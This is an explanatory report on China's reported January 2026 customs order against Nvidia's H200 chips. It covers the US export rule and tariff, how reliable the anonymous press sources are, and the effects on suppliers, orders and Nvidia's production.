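# China's January 2026 customs order against Nvidia's H200 chips

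## The H200 chip and the American rules for selling it to China

The H200 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia sells for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the week of 12 January 2026, the United States government opened a legal route for exporting it to China. Within days, Beijing appeared to block imports. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Chinese customs authorities reportedly told customs agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country. Officials also reportedly told Chinese technology companies not to buy the chip "unless necessary", while discussing exemptions for universities and research. No text of the customs order has surfaced, and the first reports included no official reason for it, so its legal standing and motive are in dispute.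 A limited number of H200s reached Chinese buyers in August 2026, but by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping the American-approved chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### What the chip does

Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, is the most powerful chip in the Hopper generation, which the faster Blackwell generation has since overtaken. It has the same processor as the 2022 H100 but faster memory and more of it, with 141 gigabytes, which Nvidia describes as nearly double the H100's capacity. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025.

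AI companies use these chips to train models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks, passing enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its output improves. Running the finished model, which happens each time a user sends a question, is called inference. Both jobs need fast arithmetic. They also need fast memory, because a chip can only calculate with numbers that have already arrived from memory. The H200's memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers data to the chip, is 4.8 terabytes (4,800 gigabytes) per second.

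Bandwidth matters most in inference. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chip must reread the model's weights for each fragment. An H200 can read 70 gigabytes of weights at most about 69 times a second, so a single user served by one chip gets no more than about 69 fragments a second from a model of that size, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Serving many users at once spreads each reading over many answers, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit sooner. Moving data between memory and logic circuits accounts for much of the time a chip takes to respond (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Training depends more on arithmetic speed, though McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that it also needs high bandwidth.

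### How Washington scores a chip

American export rules therefore use two measures, memory bandwidth and a score for raw speed called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Longer numbers are harder to process, so multiplying by length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

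Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200 at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips over some of the zeros in its data. The official definition counts only dense calculation, with nothing skipped, which halves the speed to 989.5 trillion. The score is then

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. The South China Morning Post also reported a score of 15,832, citing the brokerage Bernstein, which found that no Chinese chip then on the market scored as high. Some analysts write 15,840 because they round the speed to 990 before multiplying.

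Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker chip, for China to fit earlier American limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

| | H20 | H200 | Limit in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989.5 trillion | no separate limit |
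| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | below 21,000 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | no separate limit |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | below 6,500 GB/s |

Dividing the H200's score by the H20's gives 6.7, which is why the H200 is often described as "roughly six times" as powerful as the H20. The ratio compares only arithmetic speed. The H200's memory bandwidth is just 20% higher, so a Chinese company switching from the H20 to the H200 would gain far more in training than in inference.

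### From the 2022 controls to Trump's announcement

The US government had spent three years trying to keep chips of this class out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, or better. McGuire describes the aim as stopping China from assembling the very large numbers of chips needed to develop or run AI models at scale. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China in which it cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, closed that gap in 2023 by adding measures of total processing performance and performance density to its controls, and that Nvidia then announced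 the H20. That chip kept fast memory but gave up most of the computing speed.

In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for it. Three months later it promised to grant the licences. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links this reversal to the tariff dispute between the two countries at the time. BIS approved the H20 in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese officials were raising security concerns of their own about the chip.

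On 8 December 2025, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and elsewhere under conditions that protected national security. DW quoted another term of the deal: "25% will be paid to the United States of America." Trump added that Xi had "responded positively". The offer excluded the Blackwell chips and their planned successor, Rubin, Fortune (2025) reported. But McGuire called the H200 the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for export to China.

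BIS turned the post into regulation five weeks later, issuing a rule on 13 January 2026 that took effect on 15 January. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

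### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does not exempt any chip from needing an export licence, but it changes how officials judge applications. Until January they applied a presumption of denial, meaning they refused a licence unless the exporter could persuade them otherwise. For chips under both limits in the table, they now decide case by case and may still refuse. The presumption of denial still applies if the exporter neither supplies the required certifications nor commits to supplying them before export. The bureau expected the revision to add about 100 applications a year.

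The change also covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments to China from third countries and to sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Chinese companies could lawfully rent American chips through cloud services, but Washington moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

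An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before any shipment leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from the export beyond its testing fee. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. It must confirm that the chips do not exceed the processing score, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed stated in the application, and the exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before export.

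The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Its preamble measures this in units and the regulation itself in total processing performance, but for one model with one specification the two measures give the same limit. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85% of them went to American customers, which gave a ceiling of about 850,000 chips for China. It expected the ceiling to stay roughly the same because American buyers had largely moved on to newer chips.

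The exporter must also certify, with data, that the United States has enough of the product, that exports will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. CNAS called this condition "impossible to credibly meet". The H200 depends on the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as the Blackwell line, and TSMC's chief executive had already said that such capacity was "about three times short" of demand. CNAS opposed the sales, but the shortage it pointed to was real, and the condition gives BIS grounds to refuse a licence whenever it wants to.

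The longest part of the list concerns the buyer and how the chips will be used. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no blacklisted party takes part in the sale or gets remote access to the chips. It must describe the physical security of the site where the chips will be installed. It must also give BIS the buyer's procedures for screening customers and a list of intended remote users from China and six other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out computing power, further promises are required, including one not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

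Much of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer, and CNAS's scepticism is more convincing on this point. A cloud company such as Alibaba would have to screen its customers and report them to a foreign government even if the Chinese authorities objected, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's military and security organisations. BIS reserved the right to check the certifications by any method it deems appropriate. It may struggle to do so inside China, since the Congressional Research Service had noted in 2025 that BIS already had trouble inspecting licensed users there.

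### Why the 25% charge is a tariff

The BIS rule does not mention the 25% that Trump had announced. The government collects it under Proclamation 11002, which he signed on 14 January and which was published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips when they enter the United States. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legal obstacles to the two alternatives, an export tax and a charge for the export licence. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, which rules out the tax, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees in connection with an application for an export licence, which rules out the charge.

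An import tariff avoids both prohibitions, at least in form, provided that the chips enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they could otherwise ship directly to China, but the testing condition requires them to go through the United States first. Nvidia pays the duty when a batch of H200s arrives from Taiwan, and the laboratory tests the chips before they leave for China.

The details of the proclamation fit that purpose. The duty applies to chips within two narrow performance bands. One covers the H200, with processing scores from 14,000 to 17,500 and bandwidth from 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The other covers the MI325X, a rival chip from the American company AMD. Imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and several other domestic uses are exempt. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback,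 but Trump excluded it here. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on chips headed out of the country. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) that a company bringing such chips through the United States for a customer in any foreign country, not just China, would owe the 25%.

It is unclear whether this arrangement is legal. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service observed that critics could call this "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", since the chips enter the United States only because the government requires a test. An article in Lawfare called the charge plainly illegal. Defenders can reply that the duty might also apply to some chips for domestic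 use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by manufacturing in the United States. A court may never rule on the question, because the companies best placed to sue want the licences, and the government could stop granting them if the tariff were struck down.

### Who decides on the Chinese side

These rules govern what may leave the United States. An export licence is permission from the seller's government, and it does not require China to admit the chip or a Chinese company to buy it.

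Several Chinese agencies can obstruct H200 sales. The customs administration can keep the chips out by refusing to clear a shipment, whatever its paperwork, and it does not need a published ban to do so. CNAS noted that in 2021 China restricted fertiliser exports through customs inspections instead of an explicit prohibition, which let officials adjust the flow over time. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the technology industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, can put pressure on buyers. Officials can summon a company's managers and tell them what not to order, as they reportedly did in January.

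The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, set antitrust terms in 2020 that require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. In September 2025 it announced that Nvidia had broken the terms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can object on security grounds.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under import licences that China granted case by case, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By then, a Chinese company that wanted to use the chip in China needed the United States to approve the export and China to approve the import.

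## What Chinese officials reportedly ordered, and how good the evidence is

Almost everything publicly known about the January instructions comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times, Reuters and The Information, an American technology publication, did most of the original reporting. Many other outlets repeated their stories, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to how many sources journalists had.

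### From "limited access" to a halt on orders

The Financial Times published the first account on 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's post. Citing two people with knowledge of the matter, it reported that regulators in Beijing were discussing ways to permit limited access to the H200. The report said buyers would probably have to submit requests and explain why domestic suppliers could not meet their needs. The two people said Beijing had not made a final decision. Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025), a briefing from a policy research firm, quotes the main passage. Chakravarty of Reuters reported that Nvidia's shares had been up as much as 2% before the market opened, and that the gain shrank to about 0.6% after the Financial Times report.

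Beijing also called large technology companies to an emergency meeting soon after Trump's announcement to assess their demand for the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with ‘special circumstances’*. Later in December, Reuters reported that Nvidia hoped to start deliveries by mid-February. Beijing had not yet approved any purchase, and The Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February* quotes one of Reuters' sources as calling the plan "contingent on government approval".

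On 7 January The Information reported that officials had asked some Chinese technology companies that week to halt their H200 orders. Its reporter Wayne Ma discussed the story the same day on the publication's programme, in *China Halts Nvidia H200 Chips, Discord's Confidential IPO File, AI Developer Platform* (2026). A summary by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, attributes the report to "people familiar with the matter" without giving a number. Officials were still considering whether to let the chip in and on what terms, and they wanted to discourage companies from stockpiling it in the meantime. The Information also expected Beijing to require purchases of domestic chips.

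A day later Bloomberg reported that China would probably approve H200 imports for commercial use that quarter, while keeping the chip away from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) discusses this alongside The Information's two reports. The Bloomberg report is compatible with a temporary halt on orders, but harder to reconcile with what The Information published five days later.

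### The meetings of 13 January

On Tuesday 13 January, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the Chinese government had told some technology companies that week it would approve H200 purchases only under special circumstances, such as university research. Officials reportedly told the companies to buy the chip only when "necessary" and planned more meetings to give other companies the same message. Kachwala, who summarised the report for Reuters, wrote that it was unclear whether those meetings would bring new guidance.

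Reuters confirmed the main point with its own sources on Wednesday 14 January. Three people told Reuters that officials had summoned domestic technology companies to meetings on Tuesday and explicitly instructed them not to buy the chips unless necessary. The Information had reported the purchase guidance first, in a milder form on 7 January and a stricter form on 13 January. Reuters's 14 January article was the first to report the customs order.

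The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on 13 January too, but Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so the working day in Beijing ends before offices in Washington open. If Chinese officials met the companies during normal hours, they did so before the United States published its conditions. That makes the purchase guidance hard to explain as a reaction to the text of the rule, although Beijing had known for five weeks that Washington intended to allow the sales. Reuters dated the customs order only to "this week", so it could have come before or after the rule.

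### The customs order

GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, carried a full version of the Reuters article. Three people briefed on the matter told Reuters that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents that week that the H200 could not enter the country. Two of them and a fourth person also described Tuesday's meetings, so the article has four sources. One of the four said the officials' wording was "so severe that it is basically a ban for now", though this could change.

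Reuters described its sources as "briefed on the matter", which is weaker than The Information's "direct knowledge". It means that someone had told the sources about the order, and they may not have seen or heard it themselves. Reuters did not quote or describe any document.

Other reporting soon supported the claim that customs was keeping the chip out:

- On 15 January the regulatory news service MLex reported that Chinese server makers and technology companies had recently received a customs notice telling them to halt H200 imports. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) introduces this only with "it is understood" and does not describe its sources.
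- On 16 January the Financial Times reported that customs officials had blocked shipments and that makers of H200 parts had paused production as a result. Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), from an Azerbaijani news agency, reproduces the passage, which cites two people with knowledge of the matter.
- In late January three people told the South China Morning Post that customs officers were holding H200s at the border. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, they called H200 orders "super sensitive" and did not know when the authorities would approve imports.

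Some of these anonymous people may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so counting each newsroom's sources separately could overstate the evidence. Still, four news organisations reporting separately described the same obstacle. The pause in production is also better evidence than another anonymous quotation, because suppliers preparing for a large order lose money by stopping. Customs was very likely blocking the chip by mid-January. The exact wording of the order, which official issued it and how long it was meant to last are much less certain.

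On 15 January, Nikkei Asia reported, citing two sources, that China was drafting rules to control the total volume of advanced AI chips that domestic companies could buy from foreign makers. The rules would allow some purchases instead of banning them outright. Çelebi (2026) noted in *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions* that Reuters could not verify the report. It does not necessarily contradict the customs order, because officials still writing a quota would have had good reason to keep the chips out until they finished it.

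| Date | News organisation | What it reported | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | Financial Times | Regulators discussing limited access | Two with knowledge of the matter |
| 7 January | The Information | Purchase guidance: halt orders | "People familiar with the matter" |
| 13 January | The Information | Purchase guidance: buy only when necessary | Two with direct knowledge |
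| 14 January | Reuters | Customs order | Three briefed on the matter |
| 14 January | Reuters | Purchase guidance: buy only when necessary | Two of those three and one other |
| 15 January | Nikkei Asia | Rules on purchase volumes in draft | Two familiar with the matter |
| 15 January | MLex | Customs notice to companies | Not described |
| 16 January | Financial Times | Shipments blocked, suppliers paused | Two with knowledge of the matter |
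| Late January | South China Morning Post | Chips held at the border | Three familiar with the matter |

### How the two instructions fit together

The customs order and the purchase guidance are different measures, although many headlines merged them into a single "ban". The purchase guidance is meant to influence a company's managers before they place an order, and it reaches only the companies that officials contact. The customs order applies to chips when they arrive in China, whoever ordered them. It therefore covers resellers that officials have never summoned, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from installing H200s in a data centre abroad.

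The two instructions also conflict if taken literally. If no H200 may enter China, a company with a "necessary" use for the chip can order it but cannot receive it. The instructions are consistent only if officials intended to tell customs about exceptions, so that the customs order applied by default and each approved purchase needed its own clearance. The case-by-case import licences of August 2026 fit this reading, but no news organisation reported in January that such a procedure existed.

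It is also unclear which part of the government was behind the purchase guidance. Reuters referred only to "Chinese government officials" and did not name the agency that called Tuesday's meetings. It asked MIIT and the NDRC for comment, but that does not show that either was responsible.

### Who the "customs agents" were

In its report, Reuters did not specify whether "customs agents" meant government officers who inspect goods or customs brokers, the private firms and their staff who file clearance papers for importers. In the freight business, the phrase usually refers to brokers.

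Most English-language coverage assumed that "customs agents" meant customs officers. Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026) wrote that Beijing had ordered customs agents to block imports at the border, which only officers can do. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* similarly described agents as having been told not to let the chips in. On Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, however, 德正 (2026), in *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, translated the phrase as 报关人员, people who file customs declarations. That article credits Reuters for its information, so the translation shows how one journalist understood the English and is not separate evidence.

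MLex's report is closer to independent evidence, because the notice it describes reportedly went to server makers and technology companies, which are outside the customs service. Fintool's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Imports Days After US Approval* (2026) is more specific, reporting that Shenzhen customs told logistics companies it could not accept clearance applications for the H200. This would be nearly conclusive if it were reliable, but the article's byline is "Fintool Agent", an AI system, and it gives no source for the quoted words.

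The shipping schedule also suggests that the order went to brokers. On 7 January the United States was still processing export licences, and Nvidia was aiming for first deliveries in mid-February. Officers at Chinese ports would therefore have had few or no licensed H200s to turn away in the week of 12 January, whereas brokers preparing the paperwork could have used a warning immediately. If the South China Morning Post was right that officers were holding chips by late January, they must also have received instructions. Customs most likely told both groups, perhaps at different times.

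The chip stays out in either case. When officers stop a shipment, the importer has already filed a declaration and can ask why the goods have not cleared. But when a broker declines to file, customs has no application to refuse and the importer has little to appeal against. This may be one reason no refusal notice has become public.

### What "necessary" meant

According to The Information, the purchase guidance was "deliberately vague", and officials did not define "necessary". The Decoder suggested that this would let Beijing relax the restriction later if Chinese AI models fell behind. The vagueness also leaves the decision with officials, because companies have no published standard to check their purchases against and have to ask or do without. In December, the Financial Times had described a procedure in which buyers would explain why domestic chips were inadequate. That would have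 partly defined "necessary", but none of the reports from the week of 12 January confirmed that officials had adopted it.

University research was the only concrete example of an acceptable purpose, and it became narrower as other outlets repeated it. The Information reported that approval would come only in special circumstances, *such as* university research. In Reuters's fuller summary, the example was research and development that companies conducted in partnership with universities. Tom's Hardware then wrote that *only* university laboratories could buy the chip. Under Reuters's version, a company like Alibaba might be able to train a model on H200s for a joint project with a university, but Tom's Hardware's version would exclude it.

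Even the broader version was unsettled on 14 January. Only one of Reuters's sources mentioned exemptions for research and development and for universities, and that person said officials were still discussing them. The report leaves out how many chips a university could have, whether a company could own them and who would check their use.

Bloomberg reported on 8 January that Beijing was preparing to approve ordinary commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts. Officials may have hardened their position over the following days, or different agencies may have favoured different policies, with each newsroom hearing from people close to one of them. The reports offer too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

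Reuters's sources said that the authorities had not indicated whether the instructions were a formal ban or a temporary measure, and Reuters could not establish whether they covered existing orders or only new ones. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, according to its earlier reporting, so a restriction on new orders alone would have left a very large trade unaffected. The customs order as Reuters described it made no exception for chips already ordered, and a port officer would have no obvious reason to treat them differently. If that description was accurate, the customs order probably blocked chips from both existing and new orders.

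### What officials and Nvidia said

The fullest official comment came before the customs order. After The Information's report of 7 January, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China was "committed to basing its national development on its own strengths" and was willing to cooperate with all parties to keep supply chains stable. He neither confirmed nor denied that officials had told companies to halt their orders. China's Ministry of Commerce and MIIT did not immediately return calls that Reuters made outside business hours.

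The embassy did not immediately respond to questions about the stricter guidance on 13 January. The General Administration of Customs, MIIT and the NDRC had not replied to Reuters' requests for comment when it published its article the next day. When Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, MIIT and the NDRC again did not respond, and neither did Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek or Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

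This silence is weak evidence either way. If China had issued no such order, it could easily have denied the report, which affected one of the world's most valuable companies. But the agencies may have preferred not to discuss chip policy with a foreign news agency.

In Las Vegas in the first week of January, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese demand "high — quite high", according to *Nvidia’s chips are back in China?* (Carroll, 2026) in Quartz. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026), in Fortune's newsletter, quoted him as saying that H200s were already "flowing through the line". Huang did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing and said that Nvidia would treat purchase orders as the sign of approval. That test was risky because officials could tell a Chinese company, after it had placed an order, that it should not have.

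Nvidia said less after the restrictions tightened. It denied one detail in The Information's 13 January report, that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders, and said it did not take payment for undelivered orders. It did not answer Reuters's questions about the customs order and declined to comment on Nikkei's report about purchase rules.

### Guidance without a published text

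Chinese officials often direct companies through meetings, phone calls and unpublished notices. This is known as window guidance, a term that originally described the central bank's informal instructions to commercial banks. It works because these officials, or their colleagues, also decide on permits, subsidies and investigations. A company that ignored them might later be refused a permit or subsidy, or be investigated, even if it had broken no written rule.

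Beijing had used the method against weaker Nvidia chips months earlier. In August 2025, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, with the strongest wording for government and national security work. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

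Customs then enforced the advice. In October, three people told the Financial Times that teams of officers had spent several weeks strictly checking semiconductor shipments at major ports. The checks were initially meant to ensure that companies stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips, as regulators had advised, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. These precedents make the January reports more believable, because those reports also describe pressure on buyers combined with obstruction at the border, although the two came weeks apart in 2025 and within days of each other in January.

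A formal import ban would have followed a different procedure. China's Foreign Trade Law allows the state to restrict or prohibit imports on grounds that include national security and the need to establish a particular domestic industry. The commerce ministry, working with other departments, publishes catalogues of restricted and prohibited goods. It can also temporarily restrict or ban a product outside the catalogues if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

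The government had followed the formal procedure for other goods two weeks before the customs order. On 30 December 2025 the commerce ministry and the customs administration jointly announced the *进口许可证管理货物目录（2026 年）* (2025), the list of goods that would need an import licence in 2026. The notice cites the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations under it, including rules on ozone-depleting substances and used machinery, gives the list's effective date, and repeals the previous list. A published restriction on the H200 would have given importers its legal basis and effective date, and they could have seen whether it covered their existing orders.

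Publishing the order would also have made it easier for other countries to challenge at the World Trade Organization. The organization's rules generally forbid import bans, with exceptions that include national security, and require governments to publish new restrictions before enforcing them. If Beijing had banned the American chip in writing, it would have had to rely publicly on one of the exceptions. An oral instruction may breach the same rules, but a complainant would first have to prove that it exists.

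The legal basis for the customs order is weak on the available evidence, because nobody has produced a published measure that authorised it. Companies still could not get their chips through customs, but the government could change course without having to repeal anything. Before the end of January, Beijing had approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for some 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

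## Effects on suppliers, orders and Nvidia's production

The customs order disrupted Nvidia's supply chain before Beijing granted those first approvals. On 16 January the Financial Times reported that makers of essential H200 parts such as the printed circuit board had paused production because Chinese customs officials had blocked shipments. The newspaper's two sources said Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from Chinese customers, and that suppliers had been working around the clock to prepare for deliveries as early as March. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Dey, 2026, *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*).

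March is later than the mid-February date Reuters had reported for the first deliveries. The two dates are compatible because Nvidia planned to fill the first orders from existing stock, and the suppliers may have been working on later batches.

### Why parts makers stopped so quickly

A supplier of printed circuit boards for the H200 has good reason to stop production as soon as customs blocks the chip, without waiting to learn how long the block will last. A printed circuit board holds a chip in place and connects it to power and other components. Engineers design its wiring for one product, so a board made for the H200 will not normally fit a different chip. If the Chinese orders fall through, the supplier has spent materials and labour on boards that few others want. If it pauses, it loses some production time, but it can recover some of that by making something else or working faster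 later.

Makers of more general parts face less risk. Asia Times noted that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips both use HBM3e, a fast memory made by the South Korean company SK Hynix. Memory that Nvidia no longer needs for one generation can, in principle, go into the other.

It is unclear whether the suppliers stopped on their own initiative or on Nvidia's instructions. Nvidia had previously told some component suppliers to suspend work on the H20 after Chinese officials discouraged purchases of that chip, according to Liu in *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases*. Nvidia also has a financial interest in an early halt. According to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report, the company may place non-cancellable component orders well ahead of normal lead times. It has to pay for those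 parts even if it never sells the finished chip.

### One million orders or two million

Two weeks before the customs order, Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) gave a much higher figure for Chinese demand, citing two people who said that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 and that Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. About 100,000 of those were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia central processor. Nvidia planned to charge around $27,000 per chip, though the price would vary with volume and customer.

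| | Chips | Value at $27,000 each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders placed for 2026 | over 2 million | over $54 billion | Reuters |
| Orders Nvidia expected | over 1 million | over $27 billion | Financial Times |
| Ceiling under the American rule | about 850,000 | about $23 billion | CNAS estimate |
| Nvidia's stock in late December | 700,000 | about $19 billion | Reuters |
| Orders Beijing approved in January | about 400,000 | about $11 billion | MERICS |

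The two order figures probably measure different things. Reuters counted orders that customers had already placed for the whole year. The Financial Times reported what Nvidia expected, which may have included only the orders it thought both countries would approve. Customers may also have ordered more than they needed, hoping to get a larger share of a limited supply.

The budget of one of the largest buyers gives a rough check. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 sales, according to a South China Morning Post report that Reuters cited. An eight-chip H200 module was expected to cost about 1.5 million yuan, so the whole budget would buy

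100 billion ÷ 1.5 million × 8 ≈ 533,000 chips.

Two million chips would therefore cost nearly four times that budget. This makes the Financial Times figure look like the safer estimate of what China would have bought in a year. Demand for two million is still possible, since Reuters' sources said most of the orders came from major internet companies.

The price helps explain the demand. The H200 module cost 25% more than a module of eight H20s, which had sold for about 1.2 million yuan, but its chips had more than six times the arithmetic speed. It was also about 15% cheaper than the same hardware on the grey market, where sellers were asking more than 1.75 million yuan.

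### Who would have paid for a blocked shipment

On 8 January Reuters reported that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance for the H200 from Chinese customers, who could not cancel, claim a refund or change the configuration after ordering. One of its two sources, both briefed on the matter, said that in special circumstances a customer could offer commercial insurance or assets as collateral instead of cash. Nvidia had sometimes accepted a deposit from Chinese customers in the past, according to the Reuters article, which The Standard published as *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*.

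Nvidia denied this five days later. A spokesperson wrote that the company did not ask for money upfront and "would never require customers to pay" for chips they did not receive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients*.

The payment terms determine who would have lost money when customs stopped a shipment. Under the terms Reuters described, the Chinese customer would have had neither the chips nor its money, but under the terms Nvidia described, the customer would have owed nothing and Nvidia would have had to find another buyer.

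By 25 January, customers had not paid Nvidia in full for all the orders that Reuters had reported. Full payment for two million chips would have come to $54 billion, which Nvidia would have had to record as a liability until it delivered the chips or refunded the money. Its total liabilities on that date were $49.5 billion, according to the balance sheet in its August quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia could still have asked for full payment upfront, since Beijing told companies to halt their orders before many of them would have had to pay.

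Both accounts could also be partly right if an intermediary demanded the payment. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, which resell them to the internet companies that use them. A server maker worried about being left with unsold H200s might have insisted on advance payment even if Nvidia did not. But neither Reuters' sources nor Nvidia offered this explanation.

The 25% American tariff would be $6,750 on a chip that US customs officials valued at $27,000. Nvidia said in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. Because the duty is not refundable, Nvidia would have lost it on any shipment that China turned back after American testing, even if it later sold the chips elsewhere.

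### From the H200 to Vera Rubin and back

Nvidia had been preparing to make more H200s since December. *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*, a Reuters article republished by LexisNexis, reports that orders from China exceeded Nvidia's output that month and that the company told Chinese clients it was considering adding capacity. By the end of the month it had asked TSMC to make more of the chips, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2026. In early January Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "fired up our supply chain".

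The Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 5 March that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China. It had moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware, according to The Standard's account of the report, *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Asia Times' summary says Nvidia had decided that it could not stay in regulatory limbo between the two governments and wanted to concentrate on products with clearer prospects.

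Moving capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin was a sensible choice for a company short of it. Nvidia was already competing with Google and others for TSMC's most advanced production, so each H200 it made for China used capacity that could have gone to a newer chip with a more certain buyer. The decision also casts doubt on Nvidia's assurance in December that licensed H200 sales to China would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers. If Nvidia could move the capacity, then making the H200 must have left less of it for Vera Rubin.

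Less than two weeks later, Huang said at a press conference in San Jose that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China", had received purchase orders from many companies and was restarting H200 manufacturing. A restart implies that production had stopped, which supports the Financial Times report.

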